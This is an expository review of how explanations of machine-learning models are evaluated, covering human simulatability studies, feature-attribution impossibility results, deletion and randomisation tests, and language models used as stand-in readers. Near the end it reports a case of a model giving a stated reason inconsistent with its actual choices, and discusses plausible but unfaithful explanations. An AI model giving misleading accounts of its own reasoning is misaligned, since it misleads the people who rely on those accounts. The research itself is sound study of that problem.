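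Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They repeated this twice with further examples. Six groups saw heatmaps while studying, with a different explanation method for each group. A baseline group saw no heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps of visually striking regions, computed without the model, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests or the correct labels at any point.

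Colin and colleagues scored each method by a ratio:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = g(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = g(x))

The numerator is the accuracy of people who studied K examples with explanations, and the denominator is the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without explanations. The correct answer f(x) doesn't appear because the test is only about the model. The table gives the share of outputs that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

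| Task | No heatmap | Heatmap unrelated to the model | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (Saliency) |

In the husky task, the researchers had trained the model on biased data, and it relied on whether the background was snow or grass. The model misclassified half of the images shown, so participants couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. A heatmap that shaded the background revealed the shortcut.

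Of the three tasks, the leaf task is the closest to the situation of Chen and colleagues' alien, because the participants were laypeople who could not tell the two plant families apart by leaf shape. Three of the six methods still improved their predictions significantly. This is good evidence that people can learn about the model decision boundary without knowing the task decision boundary. The baseline group also improved, just from seeing examples of what the model did, so the SmoothGrad group's lead over it fell from 13 points in the first test to 8 in the third.

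No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows where the model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. Both species have ears, and people can't tell from shaded ears whether the model responds to their width or their points. Across the three tasks, methods were less useful when the regions they shaded looked alike in the two categories. The explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks it is hard to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

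### Predicting language models from their stated reasons

Both of those studies concerned small classifiers. A language model can write out a reason for its answer, and more recent studies have tested whether such reasons help people predict its later answers. The usual measure is **counterfactual simulatability**, which adapts the altered-input test to follow-up questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim and gives the reason that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim as well. If it doesn't, the stated reason has misled the reader about the model.

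The same paper extends the idea to tasks without fixed answers. Someone who reads the explanation that a summary "should include the key event" can predict that a summary of an article on the opening of the 2024 Olympics will mention the ceremony, though not how the summary will be worded. So we can test whether an explanation narrows down what a model will write even when it is unclear what would count as an error.

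A test of this kind has to separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the original answer, which is informative by itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) formalises the comparison with two predictions:

ŷ⁽¹⁾ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ⁽²⁾ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the person or model making the prediction, x is the original question, y is the answer to it, x′ is the follow-up and e is the stated reason. If ŷ⁽²⁾ matches the model's real answer more often than ŷ⁽¹⁾ does, the reason was useful.

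Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The original questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, had yes-or-no answers and required some general knowledge. The follow-ups altered them in seven ways, for example by changing "all birds" to "some birds". The volunteers had to predict GPT-4's answers rather than give their own.

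The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% without GPT-4's reasons to 63.4% with them. With 100 questions for each of the seven kinds of follow-up, that is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The paper's abstract says that the reasons "consistently improve" people's accuracy, but accuracy didn't improve for two of the seven kinds. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

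The volunteers' comments suggest that a stated reason helped when it contained a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. For example, one volunteer read that some American pupils receive free lunches through a national programme and used this to predict what the model would say about guaranteed lunches. A reason could also be convincing without being relevant. Another volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a plausible detail drew people away from a correct first guess.

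Hong and Roth repeated the test with language models as the predictors and found far larger gains. The stated reasons improved a weaker model's score by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this may be because the models could judge that the original answer didn't settle the follow-up. On one kind of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without reasons, worse than coin flips, so it may have been declining to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so the large gains are poor evidence about human readers.

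Even models don't always benefit from explanations of another model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes by two language models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Five other models predicted how changes to the prompt would affect the behaviour, and they did no better with the original explanations than with the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but harmed the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong predictor can already infer a lot from the transcript, so a false explanation can probably reduce its accuracy more.

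These results don't conflict with Theorem 1. Although the same model produces the answer and the reason, the reason may not describe how the model reached the answer, and Hong and Roth say they don't claim that it does. Readers who know the subject can also predict the model's answer by working out the correct one and assuming that the model will get it right.

### Why feature scores can fail for nearby inputs

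Feature-importance methods come directly from the model's behaviour, so they might seem a safer basis for prediction. People often use them to answer questions about small changes to an input. A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

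- **Completeness** means that the feature scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output on a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs such as the training data.
- **Linearity** means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Completeness can be written as follows, where φⱼ is the score of feature j, B is an input drawn from the baseline, and g now gives a number, such as a probability, instead of a category:

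Σⱼ φⱼ(x) = g(x) − E[g(B)]

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's response to small changes along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Because of completeness, anyone who knows the baseline average can add the scores to it and get the model's exact output for the input explained. These methods would therefore do perfectly in the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. This is another reason not to rely on that test, since knowing the output for one input doesn't tell people how the output would change for a slightly different one.

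An invented example shows why. A model takes a person's income and outputs the probability of approving a loan. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline consists of two people who earn $20,000 and $80,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at $50,000 minus the average of the outputs at $20,000 and $80,000. The table shows four possible models, whose outputs change in a straight line between the incomes listed.

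| Model | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

People can't tell from the sign of income's score whether a small raise would help or hurt the applicant. Income has the same positive score in models A, B and C, but a small raise would help under A, hurt under B and make no difference under C. Model D responds to a small raise exactly as A does, but its income score is negative because the two models differ for people who earn much more or much less.

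Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens very generally. They need the baseline to include inputs outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. They also need the set of possible models to be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement. Given any two local behaviours, such as "income helps" and "income hurts", there are then models that behave in these different ways and have the same score. For any rule that uses the score to decide between the two:

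specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts "income helps" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects "income helps" when "income hurts" is true. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and no rule for reading the score can do better overall.

Both quantities are worst cases over all the models considered, so the theorem means that nobody can guarantee better than guesswork for every such model. It doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time in practice, and for a linear model SHAP gives the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether each feature's score revealed which way the output would move, and whether small changes to the feature mattered much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment.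 LIME and two other gradient-based methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on images.

Gradients describe how a model's output responds to small enough changes in its input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs. If the limit on how quickly the output can change is known, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

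A SHAP score still contains information about g, as Theorem 1 requires, but that information is about a comparison with the baseline. People need a further assumption to draw conclusions about nearby inputs. That assumption could be purely about the model, for instance that it is linear. But somebody who sees a positive score for income is more likely to rely on what they know about loans. They expect lenders to prefer higher incomes, so they take the score as confirmation that a raise would help, which would be a mistake with model B.

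### How people interpret a heatmap

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a theory of how people fill such gaps. They suggest that people start by assuming that the model decides as they would themselves. When people see a heatmap of an image, they compare it with the heatmap they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and they move towards the answer that fits best. The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

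P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ꜀′ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, e is the heatmap and c is a category that the model might have chosen. P(c | x) is how likely the person thought c was before seeing the heatmap. The other term, p(e | c, x), represents how likely the person would be to offer this heatmap as a reason for c:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, eᴾ))]

eᴾ is the heatmap that people draw for category c, and sim measures how similar it is to the one they see, with 1 meaning identical. λ, the only quantity fitted to the data, controls how quickly the probability falls as the heatmaps become less alike. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to similar things.

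In one trial, participants first expected the model to label an image "toaster", but its answer was "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that they gave "toaster" a probability of 80% and "quill" 20%, and that the heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster and 0.9 to the one they would draw for a quill. If λ is 5, seeing the heatmap multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(5 × 0.6), or about 20. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 5 to 1, so participants give "quill" a probability of about 83%.

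Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, formulas and analyses before collecting the data. They used 89 photographs, of which the model had misclassified 59. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the model had given. One was the correct label. The other was the model's wrong answer or, if the model had been right, the label it was most likely to confuse with the correct one. Of these participants, 41 saw no heatmaps and 46 did. The hand-drawn heatmaps came from other participants, who marked the regions they thought were important for each label.

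The data supported all six preregistered hypotheses. Without heatmaps, participants expected the model to be right in 73% of trials. Heatmaps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points on images the model had misclassified, and made them slightly worse on images it had classified correctly. For 33 of the 89 images, people's predictions were less accurate with the heatmap than without it. The full formula matched people's answers better than their initial expectations alone did, and better than versions with a different measure of similarity or without Shepard's steady decline.

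The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's performance across the images. This analysis wasn't preregistered, and the formula starts from the answers of the group without heatmaps, so part of the correlation may come from expectations that people had before seeing any explanation. The preregistered comparison with those expectations alone is better evidence that people interpret heatmaps in roughly the way the theory describes.

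The evidence that people project their own judgement onto the model is less clear. The participants found most of the images easy, so they would have chosen the correct label whether they expected the model to think like them or just to be accurate. To distinguish these two expectations, researchers would need a task on which people are confidently wrong.

Participants in this study saw a heatmap of the image they were asked about, which Hase and Bansal would have avoided because of label leakage. This design was reasonable, since the aim was to learn how people read heatmaps, not to rank explanation methods. It also shows that leakage can depend on task intuition, because a heatmap that shades a quill gives away the answer "quill" only to someone who knows what a quill looks like.

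The theory can't describe the alien, because the alien has no idea what heatmap it would draw. But laypeople in the leaf experiment learned to predict the model's behaviour from repeated examples, so this kind of learning doesn't logically require task intuition. People who have relevant knowledge will probably use it anyway, even when the experimenter has asked only about the model. Choosing test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them keeps that knowledge from raising their scores, but doesn't stop them from using it. An explanation can then raise their scores partly by showing them that the model doesn't work the way they expected, as the shaded backgrounds may have done for people who expected it to rely on the wolf.

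## Scoring explanation methods without human participants

In a study with human participants, the quality of an explanation is hard to separate from the knowledge of its readers. Automatic tests are cheaper, and those that compare the explanation directly with the model avoid this problem. Other automatic tests replace the reader with a second machine, so the choice of machine amounts to an assumption about readers.

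### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgment should not be used to test an explanation's **faithfulness**, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They distinguish this from **plausibility**, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. For instance, a separate text generator trained on reasons that people have written will produce sensible-sounding explanations, but these may have no connection with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since a judge might mistake it for the real basis of a reoffending prediction.

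"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew what the model was computing wouldn't need an explanation. It also recommends that evaluators leave out the correct answers. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should score as well as one of a right prediction, but tests that use correct answers tend to favour explanations of what the model should have done.

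Better decisions aren't evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and decide better, although none of the highlights reflects the model's computation. (This doesn't contradict Theorem 2. To switch between words and punctuation, the system would need information about the correct answers.)

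Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so critics can always find an input where it fails.

### Deleting the highlighted features

If a heatmap is faithful, deleting the words it ranks highest should change the model's output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. Researchers turn this into two scores:

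comprehensiveness = g(x) − g(x without e)

sufficiency = g(x) − g(e alone)

Here g gives the probability of the predicted category, x is the text and e is the set of highlighted words. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite its name, a low sufficiency score.

Take an invented classifier of hotel reviews and the sentence "My husband loved Chicago". The classifier computes

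s = 2 · [Chicago] + 1 · [husband] + k · [gap] − 1

and converts s into a probability of "fake" by 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where this e is the usual mathematical constant. The first two brackets equal 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The third equals 1 if "my" has no noun after it. No review in the training data has such a gap, so the data don't determine k.

For the whole sentence, s is 2 and the probability is 0.88. One explanation highlights "Chicago" and another highlights "husband". Deleting "Chicago" lowers s to 0 and the probability to 0.50, so the first explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.38. Deleting "husband" leaves "My loved Chicago", which has a gap, and the second explanation's score therefore depends on k:

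| Value of k | Probability after deleting "husband" | Comprehensiveness of "husband" | Comprehensiveness of "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| −3 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| +3 | 0.98 | −0.10 | 0.38 |

The three versions of the classifier give identical outputs for every review that has no gap, and in all of them "Chicago" has twice the weight of "husband". Yet "husband" scores far higher than "Chicago" on the test when k is −3, and when k is +3 the test makes "husband" look like evidence that the review is genuine. These scores correctly describe how the classifier treats "My loved Chicago", but people don't write reviews like that. Replacing "husband" with "friend", a noun with no weight of its own, avoids the gap and gives 0.73 in all three versions.

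Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) object to deletion scores for this reason in *Evaluating Explanations*. They scored several methods on a film-review classifier, and LIME came first on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.32 against 0.04 for random words. They attribute its lead to the fact that LIME fits its small linear model to sentences with words missing, much like the test inputs. Another group proposed retraining the model on data without the highlighted features. The model has then been trained on inputs like the altered ones, but the score describes the retrained model rather than the original.

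A deletion test requires no assumption about people, but it does assume that the model's features contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. If a review mentions Chicago twice and one mention is enough for the prediction, deleting either mention alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

### Randomising the model

A more basic test is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned. They also shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had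 memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing gradients, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A person may well find a neatly traced outline of a bird a convincing reason for the answer "bird".

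After several layers had been randomised, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients heatmap, but so many scores had switched between positive and negative that their rank correlation with the originals was close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at heatmaps is a poor way to evaluate them.

Failing this test is a good reason not to use a method for debugging, regardless of who reads the explanations. Passing is much weaker evidence, since a method that converted the weights into meaningless noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps changed after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test only shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

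The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these pictures, highlighting the object that determined the label. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, an outline of that object may be close to the right heatmap for any network, which would make a faithful method hard to tell from an edge detector.

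### Planting a flaw

Another advantage of the two-object pictures is that the researchers know what a correct heatmap looks like. They can get similar knowledge by planting a flaw in a model's training data. If the model picks up the flaw, a useful explanation should reveal it.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Valerie Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) imitated a common mistake in filling gaps in data. They replaced the ages of 10% of the people earning over $50,000 in census records with the average age, 38. They then trained a second model, which they call an agent, to predict from explanations whether a classifier's training data contained this flaw. With SHAP explanations of 1,000 cases per classifier, the agent's accuracy was 100%. It was 75.9% with LIME and 67.3% with the classifier's predictions alone. With a single SHAP explanation, accuracy was 63.2%.

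The test measures the agent's training as well as the explanation, because the agent had practised on labelled examples of this particular flaw. A developer who opens an unfamiliar dataset doesn't know what to look for. The score shows that a reader who has learned what the flaw looks like can detect it.

### Training a machine to use explanations

Valerie Chen and colleagues generalised the procedure and called it SimEvals. The researcher chooses a question users will have to answer, trains an agent on examples that pair the information users would see with the right answer, and measures the agent's accuracy on new examples. Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The agents' figures below are for the largest amount of data tested.

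| Task | Information provided | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Input only | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Input and LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Say whether raising a feature would raise the output | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Detect the planted flaw | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

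The agents did far better than people throughout, but when an explanation helped the agents a lot, it also helped people. SHAP's poor result in the middle task fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about feature scores and nearby inputs.

The agreement on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figures come from Hase and Bansal, whose participants predicted outputs without seeing explanations of the test inputs. The agent did see them, so its perfect score with LIME may partly reflect label leakage. In the other two tasks, each human group had only 20 people.

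Agents are also poorly suited to predicting when an explanation will make people's decisions worse. A well-trained agent can learn to ignore a useless highlight, much like the ideal agent of Guo and colleagues, so extra information should rarely make its decisions worse. People can't always ignore useless highlights. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment on matching papers to reviewers in which highlights from standard methods made participants more confident and their decisions significantly worse.

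In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (2023), the simulated agents' results generally agreed with an earlier user study of professional fraud detection, which had found no significant difference among three explanation methods. This agreement provides little evidence for simulation because the user study's small sample limited its statistical power, and it may have missed a real difference. Valerie Chen and her co-authors recommend using simulations to choose which methods to test on people, not to replace those tests. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, takes the same position because simulations omit cognitive biases.

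Pruthi and colleagues had earlier proposed a design that prevents label leakage. A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", the model under explanation. During training, the student receives the teacher's predictions together with highlights of the words that mattered. During the test it receives only new texts. The value of the explanations is the improvement in how often the student matches the teacher:

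value = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without)

A is the share of new texts on which student and teacher agree. In one version of the training, the student learns both the teacher's prediction and which words the explanation highlighted. The table gives A for two students trained this way on 4,000 film reviews. One was BERT, which had already learned a lot about English from other text, and the other was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network without that prior training.

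| Highlighted words | BERT student | BiLSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| A code for the prediction | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 94.0% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Layer conductance | 94.1% | 79.5% |
| Attention | 96.0% | 78.1% |

The BERT student gained most from attention-based explanations, which highlight the words to which the teacher gives the most attention weight. The BiLSTM gained most from layer conductance, which computes its scores from the teacher's first layer, and attention came third. The "code" highlighted the opening words of a review if the prediction was positive and the next few if it was negative. Pruthi and colleagues say that the code did no better than having no explanation, and take that as evidence that their test is hard to game. In the table, the code did no better for the BERT student, but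 it raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 6.3 points, slightly more than LIME did, although they don't mark the gain as statistically significant. Random highlights also seem to have helped the BiLSTM, so some of its improvement may come from having an extra task to learn, whatever the highlights contain.

The student's prior knowledge affects how well an explanation method scores. LIME raised the score by 0.4 points for the student that started with a good knowledge of English and by 6.0 points for the one that didn't. Across different students and ways of training them, the rankings of explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several students, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them but doesn't make the students more like human readers.

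A similar test on 30 crowdworkers did not support the automatic ranking. Workers studied 40 film reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output for 20 more without them. Those who had seen random highlights got 75% right, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant, and groups of about ten are too small to establish whether the methods differ. Still, LIME had scored best on the deletion test and attention had done best overall with the machine students, and neither showed any advantage with people.

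Pruthi and colleagues use machines instead of people partly because people's preconceptions may interfere with imitating a model. But a BERT student matches 93.6% of the teacher model's predictions before it receives any explanation, so it isn't free of preconceptions either.

### Language models as readers

Large language models can read explanations without special training, so researchers have begun to use them in place of human participants. *ConSim* (Poché et al., 2025) used them to compare explanations made up of "concepts", lists of related words that describe patterns inside a classifier. The paper presented this method as a way to approximate studies with people on a large scale, which could justify running such studies later.

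A follow-up found two serious problems. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used as many wrong predictions as right ones, like Hase and Bansal, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Yet language models that received only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a reader who matched every correct prediction would need to match 40% of the errors as well to reach that score:

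0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

So the language models made many of the same mistakes as the classifier before they had any information about it, and adding explanations changed little. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist", while another listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and similar terms as evidence for it. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the language model's average score was 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model's own knowledge was less useful.

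*ConSim* had tried to remove this shortcut by renaming the categories "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on. The renaming is meant to put a reader who knows the task in the position of Chacha Chen and colleagues' alien, but it only partly works because the explanations are still in English. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a sham explanation that just named the predicted category. If a case labelled "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon", the language model can work out what "Class_0" means and sort new biographies by itself. The sham scored higher than every real concept method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier reached its predictions. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a sham in any test with renamed categories, and using more cases where the classifier is wrong.

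Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, obtained more encouraging results for the reasons that language models give for their own answers. Five language models acted as readers and predicted how 18 models, a group that included some of the readers, would answer follow-up questions. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the follow-up was a patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. The score is

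NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the readers' accuracy without the stated reason and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If a reason raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it removes a third of the errors and NSG is 0.33. For the 18 models, NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

This improvement could have come from general medical knowledge in the stated reasons. To check, Mayne and colleagues also gave readers reasons written by a different model that had behaved the same way on the question. The original model's own reasons were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This is fairly good evidence that those reasons contained something specific to the model that wrote them.

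Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the reasons misled all five readers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness, and define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's related behaviour. Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg's account, this definition makes faithfulness depend partly on who the observer is. If an observer could already predict the model perfectly, no explanation could improve their predictions, and the score would be undefined.

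There is little evidence that language models gain from explanations the way people do. In Hong and Roth's experiment, stated reasons helped the model readers far more than the volunteers, though the volunteers saw only GPT-4's reasons and the model readers also saw those of two other models. The kind of question that reasons helped with also varied. The volunteers gained most, 6 points, on follow-ups that added background facts. The stronger model gained much less on these than the weaker one, because it could already predict many of the answers.

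### Proxy tasks and stated preferences

Even if a stand-in predicted how well people can anticipate a model's output, this would leave open whether they make better decisions with the model. Anticipating the output is a **proxy task**, which researchers use because the real task is harder or more expensive to study. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to real ones.

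Their participants looked at photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify the meal as above a certain percentage of fat. In the real task, other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

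People predicted the AI's answers with 64% accuracy whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. Among people who made the real decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient list, but when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with similar meals. So the proxy task of predicting the AI didn't reveal this difference, and most decision-makers preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching errors. Their overall accuracy with explanations was 74%, about the same as the AI's 75%, so people using the AI did no better than the AI alone.

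Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but someone deciding about a meal can just accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people thought aloud as they made the real decisions, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. This fits the hypothesis, since thinking aloud probably made them look harder at the explanations, but the group was small. The two tasks also differed in that only the proxy task revealed the true fat content. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

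### Which claims a score can support

Claims about an explanation's fidelity to the model need no assumptions about people. A researcher can test whether randomising the model's weights changes a heatmap, or how much replacing "husband" with "friend" in a review changes the output, without knowing who will read the explanation. The researcher does have to make assumptions about the model and its inputs, such as which altered reviews are realistic.

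Scores from stand-ins support the claim that a reader with the same knowledge and practice could use the explanation for the same task. A SimEval agent starts with no knowledge of the subject but receives up to 1,000 examples with the right answers, while a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and may receive no practice. A fraud analyst has years of experience but has probably not worked with LIME scores.

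An explanation's usefulness for a decision can't be scored without assumptions about human intuition. When a software agent stands in for people, its score can be wrong in either direction. The agent may exploit a pattern that people would never notice, which makes the explanation look more useful than it is. It may also miss a benefit that depends on what people know. Suppose a fraud model flags a purchase because of its delivery address, and the analyst knows that the address belongs to a hotel where the customer is staying. The explanation lets her dismiss the alert. An agent without that knowledge gains nothing from it, so a researcher who screened methods by the agent's score would discard the method before any analyst had tried it.

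## How existing beliefs make an explanation helpful or misleading

The fraud analyst could dismiss the alert because she had information that the model lacked. Chen and colleagues describe two routes by which explanations can combine with people's knowledge to improve decisions. On the activation route, the explanation prompts people to use what they already know to judge whether the prediction is wrong. On the expansion route, the explanation adds to what they know about the task. Anyone who claims that an explanation improves decisions should say which route they mean, because the two require different things of people and call for different measurements.

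### Rejecting a prediction because of its reasons

The activation route depends on beliefs about **relevance** (which features should matter at all) and beliefs about **mechanism** (how a feature should affect the answer). For example, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely can accept that education is relevant and still reject a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend because he is well educated.

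People hold such beliefs before they see an explanation but can't apply them until they see one. For example, a moderator who thinks that a city's name doesn't indicate whether a review is genuine can't use this belief until a highlight shows that the classifier relied on the name. In the causal diagram, the explanation, E, now has an arrow to task intuition, H. H can then improve the person's understanding of model error, z, if explanations that look wrong to them tend to accompany wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues stress that any improvement depends on the quality of the intuition.

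With two categories, we can calculate how good it has to be. Suppose a model has accuracy a, and a person follows it except when the explanation looks wrong to them. They will do better than the model only if

P(looks wrong | prediction wrong) / P(looks wrong | prediction right) > a / (1 − a)

For Lai and Tan's classifier, which was 87% accurate, the ratio has to exceed 6.7. A reader who objects to a tenth of the explanations for correct predictions would have to object to more than two thirds of those for incorrect ones. For a model that is right half the time, any ratio above 1 is enough. So a benefit from people's objections is much easier to show if the model in the study makes a lot of mistakes.

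A false belief can lead someone to reject a correct prediction or accept a wrong one. Someone who has read that liars avoid the word "I" will object when a classifier treats "I" as a sign of a fake hotel review, and will overrule predictions that are mostly right. Someone who wrongly thinks that a defendant's neighbourhood is a good guide to reoffending will accept a mistaken prediction because the explanation cites the neighbourhood.

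Chen and colleagues also give race as an example of an irrelevant feature in predictions of reoffending. This example combines the objection that race is irrelevant to the prediction with the objection that using it is unjust. A judge may refuse to use race because it would be unjust, even if it helps predict reoffending. That can be a good reason to reject the model, but it doesn't show that a particular prediction is wrong. In a study that counts correct answers, the judge would score lower for rejecting predictions that turn out to be right.

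### Learning a pattern from the model

Chen and colleagues use the word "Chicago" to illustrate both routes. In their first example, people recognise that the word should not be used to detect fake reviews, so a prediction based on it is more likely to be wrong. In their second, the word is a real clue that people don't know about, since invented reviews tend to name the city instead of specific places.

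In this dataset the word is a real clue, so a reader who follows the first description will reject predictions that are probably right. The highlight looks the same whether the model has found a real pattern or made a mistake. To tell which, readers need evidence about the task decision boundary, f, such as the accuracy figures that Chen and colleagues recommend reporting.

Expansion also requires people to work out what the pattern means, because the highlight doesn't show that invented reviews are vague about places. Someone who learns only that "Chicago" is suspicious can't use this to judge reviews of Boston hotels. Understanding the reason lets them look for "Boston" instead, and may help them catch a vague fake that never names the city and that the classifier missed. This matters for complementary performance, because someone who only copies the model's patterns will at best match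 its accuracy.

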